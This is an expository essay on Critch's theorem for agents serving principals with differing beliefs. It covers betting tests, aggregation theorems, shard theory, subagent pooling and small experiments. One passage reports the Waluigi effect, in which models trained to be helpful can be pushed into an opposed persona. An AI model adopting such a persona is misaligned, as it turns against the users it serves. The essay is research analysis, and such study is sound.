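| Each prefers it by their own beliefs | Yes | Yes |
| Some single belief would make both prefer it | No | Yes |
| Both prefer it by Alice's beliefs, and both by Bob's | No | No |
| It has the higher total under every belief between theirs | No (30 against 40) | Yes (30 against 28) |

The totals in the last row are the same whatever the colour, so in the original example the colour policy always wastes 10 units. If the robot also takes 5 from each party to look inside the box, the total drops to 20, half of what splitting gives.

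Adding up utilities requires a common scale, but Brunnermeier and his co-authors have a second version that doesn't. They call an outcome inefficient if, for every belief between those of the parties, some alternative would be better for one party and no worse for the other. If the chance of red is 50 per cent, splitting the cake is such an alternative. If it is 90 per cent, the colour policy is worth 27 to Alice and 3 to Bob. A robot that gives Alice the whole cake with a 70 per cent chance and otherwise splits it would also be worth 27 to Alice, but 6 to Bob. When half a cake is worth 20, such an alternative exists for every belief from 10 to 90 per cent.

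This narrower range of beliefs closes a loophole in the no-betting test. Suppose Abigail and Bart have 2 units each and can put them into a project. It pays 3 to Abigail and nothing to Bart in one state of the world, the reverse in a second, and 4 to each in a third. Abigail is certain of the first state and Bart of the second. Their deal passes the test because a shared belief in the third state would support it, although both are sure that state won't happen. Gilboa and colleagues defend this result on the grounds that at least one of the two is wrong despite being certain, so they may also be wrong to rule out the third state. They admit that the possible states must be listed carefully, since adding a far-fetched one in which everybody does well could let almost any bet pass.

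The test also assumes that people have exact probabilities. Gilboa and Samuelson later argued in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that it might be too narrow for people who don't.

### Why a neutral arbiter can't honour every agreement

Suppose an arbiter has to rank policies for Alice and Bob. It seems reasonable to demand that the arbiter be as rational as they are, with one set of probabilities and one utility function, and that the arbiter side with them whenever they agree. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) and Mongin (1995) found that these two demands conflict when people differ in both beliefs and values. By Mongin's summary of his own version, the arbiter must copy one person's probabilities or one person's utilities, and if the second demand is slightly stronger, no arbiter can meet both.

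The cake example shows roughly why. Alice thinks red is 90 per cent likely, so she would give up nine units of her utility in the green case for one in the red case. Bob would trade at the opposite rate, because he puts red at 10 per cent. To side with them on every possible trade, the arbiter must value each party's units at that party's own rate. But an arbiter with a single probability for red applies one rate to both, so it can do this only if it gives one party's utility no weight.

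Critch's agent escapes because it has no such single probability. With equal starting weights, a unit of Alice's utility counts 0.45 in the red case and 0.05 in the green case, while a unit of Bob's counts 0.05 and 0.45. No single probability for red, combined with a fixed weight for each person, gives those four numbers, so the agent's expectations about the cake can't be separated from how much weight it gives each person. In the mixture problem the agent does have one probability for red, 50 per cent, but the value of each outcome depends on how the imaginary coin landed. Mongin's theorem rules this out by assuming that an outcome has the same value in every state. Critch concedes that many people would consider it a type error to tie facts to values in this way.

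According to Mongin, most writers on the impossibility theorem prefer to keep the arbiter rational and give up the duty to follow every unanimous preference, but Critch keeps the duty. Loosening the standard of rationality does little to avoid the impossibility, since *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty* extends it to a much wider class of decision models.

The 2004 paper by Gilboa and colleagues takes a middle position by requiring the arbiter to follow the parties' agreement only when they share the beliefs that matter to the choice. It follows that the arbiter's utilities are a weighted average of the parties' utilities, and the arbiter's probabilities are a weighted average of their probabilities. This arbiter acts like the designer who blends the beliefs first and therefore splits the cake.

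Averaging two people's beliefs can give different results depending on whether you average before or after they update on evidence. Suppose Alice gives every cake a 70 per cent chance of being red and Bob gives it 50. The simple average is 60. Seeing a red cake changes neither forecast for the next one, so the average is still 60. But an arbiter who had averaged their forecasts for the whole run, and then applied Bayes' rule to the red cake, would now say 61.7. With a simple average, the two methods agree only if Alice's weight grows as her predictions come true, as in Critch's theorem. A geometric average also avoids the mismatch.

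Shared beliefs can mislead an arbiter too. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that the restricted rule can force the arbiter to follow a preference that everyone would drop after pooling what they know. Suppose a prize is in one of three boxes. Alice has seen that the first is empty, and Bob has seen that the second is empty, so each gives the third a 50 per cent chance. They must choose between a bet that gives them 10 units each if the prize is not in the third box and a bet that gives them 9 each if it is. Both prefer the first bet, and since they agree about the third box, the arbiter must follow their preference. But together they know that the prize is in the third box. An arbiter informed enough to apply the rule could have worked this out, because the zeros in their probabilities show which boxes they have seen. Mongin used his urn to raise a similar objection to his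 own restricted rule.

A still weaker principle would require the arbiter to respect only preferences that last as evidence accumulates. If Alice and Bob both learn from a long run of cakes, their forecasts converge and they lose interest in betting on the next colour, so the arbiter may ignore the bet. But the arbiter must respect their preference for half a cake each over a fair coin toss for a whole one, because it survives any amount of evidence. The arbiter can then form beliefs from the evidence instead of averaging opinions. The principle helps less if the parties never learn, because if Alice stays at 70 per cent and Bob at 50, they will disagree about the thousandth cake as much as about the first and will still want to bet.

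### What the bet replaces

The obvious objection to all these tests is that Alice and Bob are adults who can decide for themselves what to risk. This objection is strongest if probabilities are only a way to describe preferences, because betting on oil is then no more suspect than swapping fruit. Gilboa and colleagues call that view of probability coherent but reject it, because we ask experts what is likely but not what we should enjoy.

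They also argue that the reply fails for institutions that handle other people's money. A pension fund that earned half the market's return could not excuse this by saying it had adopted unusually hopeful beliefs for its members. This matters for Critch's theorem because the principals he has in mind include companies and states. Citizens who don't share their government's forecast would still lose priority if the forecast proved wrong.

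Critch's own defence of Pareto optimality is more practical. He wants a plan that beats each party's fallback, and whoever draws it up may not know what those fallbacks are. Suppose each party's fallback is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 30, independently of the other's. There is then a 44 per cent chance that both will accept an even split, and an 81 per cent chance that both will accept the colour policy.

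The fallback may also be a bet, and a worse one. Suppose that without a deal Alice and Bob will fight over the cake, that the fight reduces its value to the winner from 30 to 27, and that each is 90 per cent sure of winning. Each expects 24.3 from fighting, so both would reject an even split, worth 20 to each, but accept the colour policy, which each values at 27. If both instead thought the fight and the colour were fair toss-ups, each would expect 13.5 from fighting and 15 from the colour policy. The colour policy therefore passes the no-betting test when it replaces the fight, although it fails when it replaces an even split.

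Critch did the work to avert a race between nations. Two nations that race because each expects to win are much more like the parties in the fight than those calmly dividing a cake. Banning bets inside their joint policy could leave them with a more destructive bet outside it. This is the best argument for the colour policy, but it applies only if the parties would refuse a policy without the bet.

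### Critch's reservations

Critch told Filan that his result is partly a negative one, and that the dynamics it describes lead to many bad outcomes. He thinks it shows a conflict between cooperation and fairness. Bets make a deal more attractive to everyone at the start, but they reward whoever begins with more accurate beliefs, which he thinks is unfair to the others. He would add fairness as a constraint, but said he didn't yet know what the right rule would be.

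When asked how the research could do harm, he imagined someone simply applying the formula. People would sign up because the policy looked excellent according to their own beliefs, and those whose beliefs were wrong would be badly hurt. He thought this was unlikely, but perhaps the most likely way for the idea to have a large negative effect.

Filan suggested that society already accepts institutions that reward better information, such as the stock market. Critch, a former trader, wouldn't abolish it, but he objected that it gives a lot of resources to institutions that are good at predicting it. He could imagine a future in which informed trade is a right, as education is now.

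Filan also pointed out that people who know little about companies can buy an index fund, which holds the whole market. Principals can do something similar under Critch's rule if there are at least three of them. Suppose Carol has no opinion about cakes and adopts the average of Alice's and Bob's probabilities, weighted by their current weights. Her share of the weight then stays the same whatever colours appear. A principal who doubts its own forecasts could protect itself this way if it knows the others' forecasts, but the people Critch worries about wouldn't think they needed to, because they are confident in their wrong forecasts.

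### When the loser wants to leave

After a red cake, Alice and Bob will never both want to cancel the policy, because any change that helps Bob now takes cake from Alice. The danger is that Bob withdraws without Alice's agreement.

Suppose that either party can withdraw once the colour is known, that the robot then does nothing, and that each party can get something worth 5 elsewhere. The loser always withdraws, so the colour policy is worth 5 to each party instead of 27. The robot can keep the loser in by leaving him a chance of getting some cake. If the cake is red, for example, it can toss a weighted coin that gives Alice the whole cake with probability three quarters and otherwise splits it. Bob stays if he has to decide before the toss, since he expects 5 either way. Before anyone sees the cake, this policy is worth 25.25 to each party. Each extra unit the loser could get elsewhere lowers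 that value by 0.35, and at 20 the only policy that keeps both parties in is splitting.

The parties can restore the full 27 if each hands over a deposit worth more than 5 that it loses by withdrawing. Two people with a cake could leave their deposits with a neighbour, but two states may have nobody to hold theirs. Critch told Filan that the RAND Corporation had commissioned Aumann, Thomas Schelling and others to devise protocols for nuclear disarmament, and that they said they had failed.

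In a long agreement, whether the loser is tempted to leave depends on whether he still trusts his own forecasts. Suppose Alice gives each cake a 70 per cent chance of being red, Bob gives it 50, and the odds have reached 4 to 1 in her favour, so she now gets whole cakes. If Bob still trusts his model, he expects to get half of each cake again after about eight more, and he may prefer to wait. If the red cakes have changed his mind, he expects the odds to move further against him and wants to leave at once.

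If Bob were released because he relied on a forecast that did badly, every loser would have to be released, since whoever loses weight under this rule has always given the observations a lower probability than the winner did. If Alice knew that beforehand, she would have no reason to offer Bob a green cake in exchange for a red one.

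## Does the theorem apply to the values inside a single agent?

A single agent can also have to serve several parties, in effect, if its own values conflict. Someone who wants to be both a good parent and a concert pianist has to divide their evenings between the two. Critch briefly imagines a human who behaves, "implicitly and approximately", as a Pareto optimal policy would for several outlooks, each with its own beliefs and utility function. He doesn't argue that anyone behaves this way.

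The proof never uses the fact that the principals are separate people, so its conclusion holds for any composite agent that meets its conditions.

| In the theorem | In a composite agent | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Internal value | Only if the value is developed enough to have a utility function |
| Prior | The probabilities in that value's world model | Only if the values have separate models |
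| Same actions and observations for all | One body and one set of senses | Yes |
| Policy | What the agent would do after every possible history | Yes, though nobody chose it in advance |
| Common knowledge of priors and policy | Each value's influence takes account of the other values' forecasts | Doubtful |
| Memory of the whole history | The agent's memory, or a stored record of weights and beliefs | Partly |
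| Ex ante Pareto optimality | No other behaviour would be better for one value, by its own world model, without being worse for another | Disputed |

If an agent's behaviour is ex ante Pareto optimal for its values, some set of weights describes that behaviour, even if nothing inside the agent looks like a list of weights. *A fungibility theorem* made this point about one person with several values, but that person had a single set of beliefs, so the weights never moved. The weights can move only if different values are paired with different expectations.

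### Do internal values have their own world models?

*Shard theory* is a proposal about how values form in brains and in artificial systems that learn from reward. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, summarises the essay in which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set it out. They describe human values as shards, which are influences that become active in particular contexts and affect decisions. Suppose someone tells a joke and a friend smiles. The smile triggers reward in the joke-teller's brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to tell the joke. Events like this build up a friendship shard, which pushes the person towards similar behaviour in similar situations.

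Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who learns to get juice. The baby first acquires a reflex to grab any juice in front of it. Once it can represent juice that is out of sight, it sometimes turns round, sees the juice and drinks, and the reward strengthens both the turning and the grabbing. Later the baby learns to plan, and several shards influence each plan, which Pope and Turner call bidding. The juice shard makes the baby more likely to adopt plans that lead to juice "according to the world model". On this account, the shards push towards different things but all rely on one world model, which the baby has learned largely by predicting what it will sense.

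*Shard Theory*, an overview of the same research programme, allows for separate world models within one agent. A shard is a circuit in a neural network that must be able to detect whatever activates it, such as a red lollipop. Shards that share feature detectors have one world model between them, whereas a shard with private detectors has its own way of dividing up the world, which guides behaviour only when that shard is active. The overview leaves open how much sharing there is, and says that the whole programme will probably not work out.

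Two values can share detectors and still assign different probabilities. For example, both could use the same circuit to recognise clouds but use different estimates of how often clouds bring rain.

Richard Ngo has criticised shard theory for mostly restating a common assumption about neural networks, that they are collections of heuristics. He would rather study subagents that form in layers, an idea he traces to Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind*. Heuristics combine into larger and larger parts, which become more goal-directed at each level. For example, many small habits of caring about other people might combine into a utilitarian part that plans for everyone's welfare. Ngo says shard theorists neglect how this happens because they are so keen to reject the idea that a mind is a single rational maximiser. Turner has accepted that there is a substantial gap between the simple shards in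 the theory and the sophisticated ones that are supposed to negotiate.

A reflex to grab visible juice has no utility function and makes no forecasts, so it can't gain or lose weight under Critch's theorem by predicting well or badly. Pope and Turner estimate that most shards are optimisers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is. If the theorem applies inside a mind at all, it probably applies to a few large parts near the top of Ngo's hierarchy.

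Ngo has since co-written a mathematical account of such parts, *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025), which represents each subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes. In the most developed version of the account, this distribution stands for both what the subagent expects and what it favours. Each subagent therefore has its own model by definition, but its beliefs are not independent of its goals.

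### Shared, overlapping and separate models

The garden example illustrates the effect of different amounts of sharing. Suppose the robot now has a single owner, and training has given it two internal values, one for tomatoes and one for beans. Each morning it can water the tomatoes, water the beans or divide the water. Giving one bed all the water is worth 10 to that bed's value and nothing to the other, while dividing the water is worth 6.5 to each. The two values start with equal weights. The robot gives the tomatoes all the water when the tomato value's current weight is above 0.65, gives the beans all the water when that weight is below 0.35, and divides the water when it is in between.

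Before watering each morning, the robot observes whether the soil is dry and whether there are bees. Neither observation changes what the water is worth, and the robot's actions don't affect later observations. The two observations are independent of each other and of those on other mornings.

If both values rely on one world model, each observation has the same probability under both, so the likelihood ratio is always 1 and the weights stay at one half.

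Now suppose the values share a soil model, which makes dry soil 60 per cent likely, but have different bee models. The tomato value's model makes bees 75 per cent likely and the bean value's makes them 50 per cent likely. A dry morning with bees has a probability of 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 under the tomato value's models and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 under the bean value's. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, the same as for the bees alone, because the shared soil probability cancels. Soil readings therefore never change the weights, whereas a morning without bees halves the tomato value's odds.

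If the values had completely separate models, their predictions about the soil might also differ. If the tomato value's model gives dry soil a probability of 80 per cent and the bean value's model gives it 40 per cent, a dry reading doubles the tomato value's odds and a damp one divides them by three. The table gives the tomato value's weight after each morning's observations.

| Observations | One shared model | Shared soil model, different bee models | Separate models |
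|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, bees | 0.50 | 0.60 | **0.75** |
| Damp, bees | 0.50 | **0.69** | 0.60 |
| Dry, no bees | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Dry, bees | 0.50 | 0.63 | **0.82** |

Bold marks the mornings when the robot waters only the tomatoes. It always divides the water when its values share one model. With overlapping models, it waters only the tomatoes on one morning, a damp one when it would have divided the water if the models were separate.

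The soil could still matter indirectly if the bee forecasts depended on it. If the tomato value's model predicted bees mainly on dry mornings, seeing a bee on a damp morning would count against that model. The soil reading would not change the weights by itself, but it would affect how much the bee sighting changed them.

If the robot never looked for bees, its overlapping models would have the same effect as one shared model. If the values in a real agent share most of their perception, as Pope and Turner's account suggests, then under the theorem the values' weights would change only when the agent attends to something that their specialised models predict differently.

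Some values may have no forecast for some observations. A value about beans that has no concept of bees has no forecast for seeing them, so the formula has no probability by which to multiply that value's weight. One fix would be to use the other value's forecast in its place, so that seeing bees leaves the weights unchanged. The theorem doesn't require this fix, because it assumes that every principal has a probability for every observation.

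### Why would the parts reach a Pareto optimal policy?

An agent whose behaviour isn't Pareto optimal has something to gain by reorganising itself, if it can. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued for a version of this claim, though he earlier argued for nearly the opposite.

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth described an agent that prefers anchovy pizza when it has anchovy and mushroom pizza when it has mushroom, and so never trades one for the other. No utility function over pizzas describes this agent, but a committee does, in which one internal value prefers anchovy, another prefers mushroom, and each can veto a trade. *Why Not Subagents?* recalls that his interest came from financial markets, where he argued that nobody can exploit a market of utility-maximising traders, although the market as a whole does not maximise a utility function. He concluded that a committee was a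 natural alternative to a single maximiser as a model of an agent.

Four years later, in the same follow-up post, Wentworth wrote that he had been wrong. An agent whose parts veto one another's trades can end up with something that every part ranks below an available alternative. Suppose it has a mushroom pizza and can get one with extra cheese only by first trading for an anchovy pizza.

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Mushroom with extra cheese |
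|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to the mushroom value | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Worth to the anchovy value | 2 | 5 | 3 |

Both values rank the last pizza above the first. But the mushroom value vetoes the first trade, and if it didn't, the anchovy value would veto the second. Committing to both trades would satisfy both values better. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that agents like this will tend to make such commitments, or modify themselves, until their preferences are more complete.

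The gain from the extra cheese doesn't depend on any disagreement about facts. If the values also had different world models, they would be missing gains from bets too, and a commitment that captured those gains would have to let the values' weights change as the bets were settled. So if Wentworth's revised argument works, it also supports settling bets among an agent's values.

A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* objects that the argument covers only one way of making decisions, a short-sighted veto on each trade. An agent that judged whole sequences of trades could get the extra cheese without deciding how much weight to give each value. This is a good objection to the claim that the agent must end up with a utility function. It is a weaker objection to using Critch's theorem, which shows only that, if the agent can toss coins, each Pareto optimal policy for a given problem fits some set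 of weights. The agent's choices of pizza could fit one pair of weights and its choices of career another. But if the pizzas and careers form one larger problem, an agent with different weights for each could usually gain by trading one against the other.

The two speakers in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* disagree about how strong the pressure is to collect such gains. One argues that competition favours systems that nobody can drain of resources, but gives them no comparable reason to avoid path-dependent preferences like the pizza owner's. The other doesn't expect very capable AI systems to pass up free gains.

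In his post on influence betting, Demski left out the robot and its designer and applied Critch's theorem to a coalition of agents who choose a policy for themselves. He assumed that these agents can reach a Pareto optimal agreement, but it is uncertain whether the parts of a single agent can. The *Shard Theory* overview suggests how they might. Large shards can affect the world only through one body, so each does better under a common policy that gives it what it wants in the situations it cares about. The closer they come to perfect negotiation, the more the agent behaves as if it maximised a blend of their utility functions. Critch's theorem implies that the proportions of the blend will stay fixed only if the shards make the same predictions.

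Training might also produce some coherence without any negotiation. Pope and Turner expect reward to eliminate dithering, such as a baby turning back and forth between juice and a friendly adult.

### Where the comparison with separate parties breaks down

Training of this kind favours behaviour that earns more reward, which may not be the behaviour that is best according to each value's own world model. In the garden, dividing the water is worth 13 in total, while watering one bed is worth 10. If the owner rewards the robot for the total, training will teach it to divide the water every morning, whatever its two values' models predict about the bees. Training will therefore remove the bets that ex ante Pareto optimality requires. This may be the most serious objection to applying the theorem to trained agents, because it holds even if training works perfectly.

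Reinforcement also gives out influence according to reward, not predictive accuracy. In Pope and Turner's account, a shard grows stronger when reward follows the thoughts and actions it produced, so prediction helps a shard only if it leads to more reward. If a gloomy part of someone correctly predicts that a joke will fall flat, no reward follows, and that part does not grow stronger.

The overview does describe a possible exception. It suggests that the brain also learns by testing its predictions against what it then perceives, which could strengthen the circuits that predict well. But one shard might then be able to hold back another by steering the person away from certain thoughts, so that those thoughts never get credit for accurate forecasts. Under Critch's rule, once the agent has made an observation, no principal can stop a rival's successful prediction of it from counting in the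 rival's favour.

There is also no moment of agreement on a policy among the values. Internal values and their world models don't exist before the first observation, because experience creates them. The choice of starting date changes the weights. In the separate-models column, the tomato value ends with a weight of 0.82 if the count starts at equal weights on the first morning, and 0.75 if it starts at equal weights on the third. The theorem doesn't specify the right starting date for a value that formed gradually.

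Nothing enforces an agreement between the values, either. Alice and Bob could leave deposits with a neighbour, but the values inside one person have no third party to hold deposits. The overview gives the example of someone who alternates between carefully avoiding bars and binge drinking. Most of the person's shards limit the drinking by avoiding anything to do with alcohol. When a reminder of alcohol does appear, the drinking shard suddenly gains influence and takes over, although it hasn't predicted anything better than the others.

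The theorem allows some dependence on context. For example, a value that concerns only social gatherings can have a utility function that depends only on them. But its expected utility must still count in every decision that affects social gatherings, including those the agent makes while the value is inactive. A shard that influences behaviour only when something triggers it doesn't meet this condition.

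Separate world models also make Pareto optimality harder to reach. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows that rational traders with private information can't always reach an efficient deal. Values with private feature detectors could have the same problem, because one value's forecasts might not be available to the rest of the agent. Sharing all their detectors would make an efficient arrangement easier to reach, but it would also tend to remove the disagreements that make the weights move.

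Finally, Critch notes that his model is "Cartesian", meaning that it assumes a clear boundary between the agent's inner workings and its environment. The agent's actions can change the environment but not a principal's utility function or prior. A single agent's actions, however, can change its own internal values. The overview mentions someone who turns down a prestigious law school for fear of strengthening an egotistical streak, and people who avoid heroin because they foresee what it would do to their other values. In both cases, the person is choosing which values to have later, a choice that Critch's model leaves out.

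Critch worries about the boundary between the agent and its environment because someone might copy or simulate the agent. His proof assumes that the best action after one history doesn't depend on what the agent would have done after another. This can fail if someone simulates the agent to see what it would do in other circumstances and then treats it accordingly. He knew of no equivalent result for an agent that is part of its own environment.

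### A rival rule for combining subagents

Lee and colleagues combine their subagents by a different rule, called *logarithmic pooling*. For each outcome, the rule raises each subagent's probability to the power of that subagent's weight and multiplies the results together. It then rescales these products so that they sum to one across all outcomes.

This rule is based on how language models learn. Training adjusts a model to raise the logarithm of the probability it gives to real text, so Lee and colleagues treat the logarithm of the probability a subagent gives an outcome as the subagent's utility from that outcome. They then add up the utilities with fixed weights, as Harsanyi did, and convert the total back into probabilities.

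A subagent benefits from joining if outcomes drawn from the pool give it higher average utility than outcomes drawn from its own distribution, its fallback. Suppose a garden bed can be planted with tomatoes, beans or a mix of both. With equal weights, the rule gives the following results.

| | Tomatoes | Beans | Mixed bed | Average utility to each subagent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato subagent alone | 20% | 1% | 79% | −0.554 (its own) |
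| Bean subagent alone | 1% | 20% | 79% | −0.554 (its own) |
| Logarithmic pool | 5.1% | 5.1% | 89.8% | −0.528 |
| Simple average | 10.5% | 10.5% | 79% | −0.839 |

Both subagents gain from the logarithmic pool, which raises the probability of the mixed bed they both favour, and both lose from the simple average. Lee and colleagues prove that a weighted average can never make one subagent better off without making another worse off. When there are only two possible outcomes, logarithmic pooling can't do this for two subagents either, and for some sets of subagents, no choice of weights lets them all gain from it.

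These subagents can't both gain from pooling over two outcomes, because they judge outcomes drawn from the same pool and so have no conflicting expectations to bet on. Alice and Bob can both gain from a bet on two colours because their expectations do conflict.

Their standard for a gain is also rather lenient. A guaranteed mixed bed would be worth −0.236 to the tomato subagent, much better than what it gets alone. Its own distribution is therefore a poor fallback for an agent that could freely choose an outcome.

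The analysis covers a single moment and has no rule for changing the weights as observations arrive. If the weights stay fixed, a subagent gains no influence by predicting well. Suppose two subagents hold Alice's and Bob's forecasts of 70 and 50 per cent for a red cake. With equal weights, their logarithmic pool gives red a probability of 60.4 per cent, and that figure is the same after a hundred red cakes. The neighbour who began at even odds between the two models would start at 60 per cent and reach almost 70 per cent after the same hundred cakes.

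Training could still change the weights, although Lee and colleagues don't study this process. Their formulas imply that training only the weights would move them to the values at which the pool predicts best. Suppose 60 per cent of cakes are really red. The subagent with Alice's forecast would end up with a weight of about 0.48, and the pool's forecast would be exactly right because the two subagents' errors cancel out. Under Critch's rule, Bob would instead end up with nearly all the weight, because his forecast is slightly less wrong than Alice's.

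Weights in the pool can also change for reasons unrelated to prediction. Suppose trainers increase the weight of a helpful persona in a language model while keeping the model's overall behaviour close to the original. Lee and colleagues prove that if the increase is large enough relative to the permitted change in behaviour, and other friendly components don't lose weight, an opposed persona must gain weight. They offer this as an explanation for the *Waluigi effect*, the reported tendency of models trained to be helpful to become easier to push into the opposite character.

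In the kind of hierarchy Ngo describes, subagents can have parts of their own. Lee and colleagues show that a subagent can gain from joining a group while one of its parts loses. A policy that suits the large parts of a mind may therefore be bad for the smaller values inside them.

They also prove that any distribution that gives every outcome a nonzero probability can come from many different sets of subagents. So we can't tell from an agent's probabilities at one moment which values it contains or whether those values have separate world models. Evidence of bet-settling would have to come from behaviour over time, in the form of priorities that shift after observations to which the values' world models had assigned different probabilities.

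## What has been observed when control passes to the better predictor?

Desai and colleagues built an agent that follows Critch's rule and ran it in an adapted version of FrozenLake, a standard test environment in which an agent crosses a small simulated grid one square at a time, moving north, south, east or west. The agent always observes which square it is on, and it earns a reward by reaching a goal square. They added a second goal so that the two principals could want different ones.

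The principals also disagree about how slippery the ice is. Principal 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that each move has a 20 per cent chance of failing, in which case the agent slides to a neighbouring square it didn't choose.

The only thing hidden from the agent is which principal's model is true, so its decisions depend only on its position and Principal 1's current weight. Desai and colleagues computed the policy by *point-based value iteration*, which finds the best action for a sample of beliefs (331 here) and uses the results to approximate the policy for the rest.

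### Eight moves without a slip

In the first run, every move succeeded, as Principal 1 expected. The agent set off towards goal 2 in the top right corner. By the ninth frame it had made eight successful moves, and it turned downwards towards goal 1.

Principal 1 gave those eight successes a probability of 1, and Principal 2 gave them 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 0.17, so the likelihood ratio was about 6 to 1. The main text doesn't give the starting weights, so we know how much Principal 1's odds had risen by the turn but not the odds themselves. The table shows two possibilities.

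| Successful moves | Principal 2's probability for this run | Likelihood ratio | Principal 1's weight, starting at 0.5 | Principal 1's weight, starting at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 2.4 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 6.0 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 12 | 0.07 | 14.6 | 0.94 | 0.78 |

The detour towards goal 2 suits both principals, even though it looks wasteful. Suppose goal 1 is seven moves from where the agent turns, so the whole trip takes 15 moves, and nobody minds the delay. Principal 1 is certain that the agent will never slip and will therefore turn and reach goal 1. Principal 2 thinks the agent has a 96 per cent chance of slipping at least once in those 15 moves, and after a slip it goes to goal 2. Each principal is almost sure of getting the goal they want. If the agent had picked a goal at the start, one of them would have expected nothing.

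In the second run, moves could fail, and the first one did. Principal 1 had ruled out failure, so its weight immediately fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2. Any failed move permanently removes Principal 1's influence, whereas each successful move multiplies its odds by only 1.25.

### What the loser still expects

Desai and colleagues also wanted to know when a losing principal would be tempted to end the cooperation. For every position and weight that came up in the two runs, they simulated the rest of the trip 100 times in the world the losing principal believed in, and averaged the rewards.

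In the first run, Principal 2 kept expecting a high chance of success until the ninth frame, and the estimate dropped sharply only after the agent turned. In the second run, Principal 1's estimate collapsed at the first slip.

Principal 2's slow disappointment makes sense because it never stops believing that the ice is slippery. If the agent has seven moves left when it turns, Principal 2 still sees a 79 per cent chance that it will slip on the way and go back to goal 2. The chance is 59 per cent with four moves left and 20 per cent with one. Principal 2 loses hope only because time is running out. Like Bob when he still trusts his model after a run of red cakes, it has little reason to withdraw until late in the trip.

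The experiment shows that the rule can be computed and how an agent following it behaves. It isn't independent evidence for the theorem, because Desai and colleagues used the theorem to compute the agent's policy. The reviewers asked for more experiments and pointed out that this one had very few states and nothing hidden in the principals' own models. The main text reports one run in each world and doesn't compare the agent with one that has fixed weights. It also covers only an extreme disagreement, in which one principal is certain. A case where both principals are somewhat wrong would have been more informative, because the agent would have to work out from a noisy record which is less wrong.

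### A hunter made of four modules

Well before Critch's theorem, engineers used predictions to determine which part of a system takes control. *Multiple Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Doya, Samejima and colleagues, 2002) described a system made of several modules, each with a model that predicts what will happen next and a controller that chooses actions. After every observation, the system uses Bayes' rule to give each module a *responsibility*, which is higher the better the module predicted what happened. Responsibilities add up to one, like the current weights in Critch's theorem.

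The system was tested on a game in which a hunter chases its prey around a 7-by-7 grid whose edges wrap round. The prey moves diagonally in one of four directions, which the program picks at random for each trial and doesn't reveal. The hunter gets 10 points for a catch and loses 1 for every step, and the trial ends after 100 steps if the hunter hasn't caught the prey.

Each module uses its own model of where the prey is going to estimate how many points a move will bring. To choose a move, the system multiplies each module's estimate by that module's responsibility and adds the results. Critch's formula has the same form, with current weights in place of responsibilities.

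The modules started with no knowledge of the four directions. During training each came to specialise in one, and the hunter's performance approached the theoretical optimum. A rival system, which assigned control by how well each module estimated future reward, did not do significantly better than an ordinary learner without modules. Doya and colleagues suggest this is because distant prey is worth about the same whichever way it is going, whereas a single movement reveals its direction. But they had to modify the rival, because the original version relied on an explicit signal that the situation had changed. The comparison therefore supports using predictions in this game, but it doesn't show how well the rival could do with that signal.

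The crucial difference from Critch's agent is that all four modules share one reward. When the prey turns out to be moving north-east, the north-east module takes over, and the other three lose no reward because all four are rewarded for catching the same prey. If one module had been rewarded for catching the prey and another for letting it escape, the same formula would have determined whether it got away.

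The hunter also gradually forgets old evidence, because the system raises the previous responsibilities to a power below 1 before each new observation. With the power of 0.8 used in the hunting game, even an endless record counts for no more than five new observations. On Principal 1's ice, the same forgetting would keep a run of successes from ever producing a likelihood ratio above 1.25 to the fifth power, or about 3 to 1, which is half the ratio the agent had reached when it turned. Forgetting is sensible for a hunter whose prey may change direction in the next trial, but Critch's principals agreed to a bet on the whole run, so for them an old success counts as much as a recent one.

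### Modules that seem to want different things

Doya and colleagues also used the system to swing up a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly, so the controller has to rock it back and forth until it has enough momentum. The reward depends on the height of the tip, with a penalty for the force used.

With two modules, one learned to predict the pendulum's motion near the bottom and the other near the top. The first module's controller pushed the pendulum away from the bottom, and the second held it upright. Each module also learned its own approximation of the reward, one with its lowest point at the bottom and the other with its peak at the top. These were approximations of two parts of the same reward curve, though an observer might conclude that the modules had separate goals, to escape and to balance. The parts of a composite agent can therefore push in different directions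 without having different values.

Responsibility affects learning as well as control. A module with 90 per cent of the responsibility gets nine times as much of each correction as a module with 10 per cent, so the module that already predicts best in a situation learns most from it. Critch's principals do not change in this way, because their priors and utility functions are fixed from the start.

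This division of learning takes time to develop. In another test with four modules, Doya and colleagues trained the system on one pendulum for 50 trials, then began alternating it with one ten times as long and a fifth as heavy. At first the system failed to swing up the new pendulum and got worse at the old one, because the same modules were adapting to both. After about 80 trials the modules began to specialise in one pendulum or the other, and the system could swing up both.

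### Guessing before lifting

The hunter's method of sharing control came from a theory of human movement. In *MOSAIC Model for Sensorimotor Learning and Control* (2001), Haruno, Wolpert and Kawato proposed that the brain contains many pairs of predictors and controllers, each pair suited to certain objects or conditions. Their model can also choose a controller before a movement begins, using cues such as an object's shape.

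Suppose a suitcase looks full, and past experience gives the heavy-object controller a responsibility of 0.8 and the light-object controller 0.2. The arm starts to lift, and the suitcase flies up. If the light-object predictor gave that motion ten times the probability the heavy-object predictor did, the odds move from 4 to 1 in favour of heavy to 10 to 4 in favour of light, and the light-object controller's responsibility rises to about 0.71. Haruno and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of an arm handling objects. When they gave an object of familiar shape unfamiliar dynamics, the model first activated the wrong modules and then switched to the right ones during the movement.

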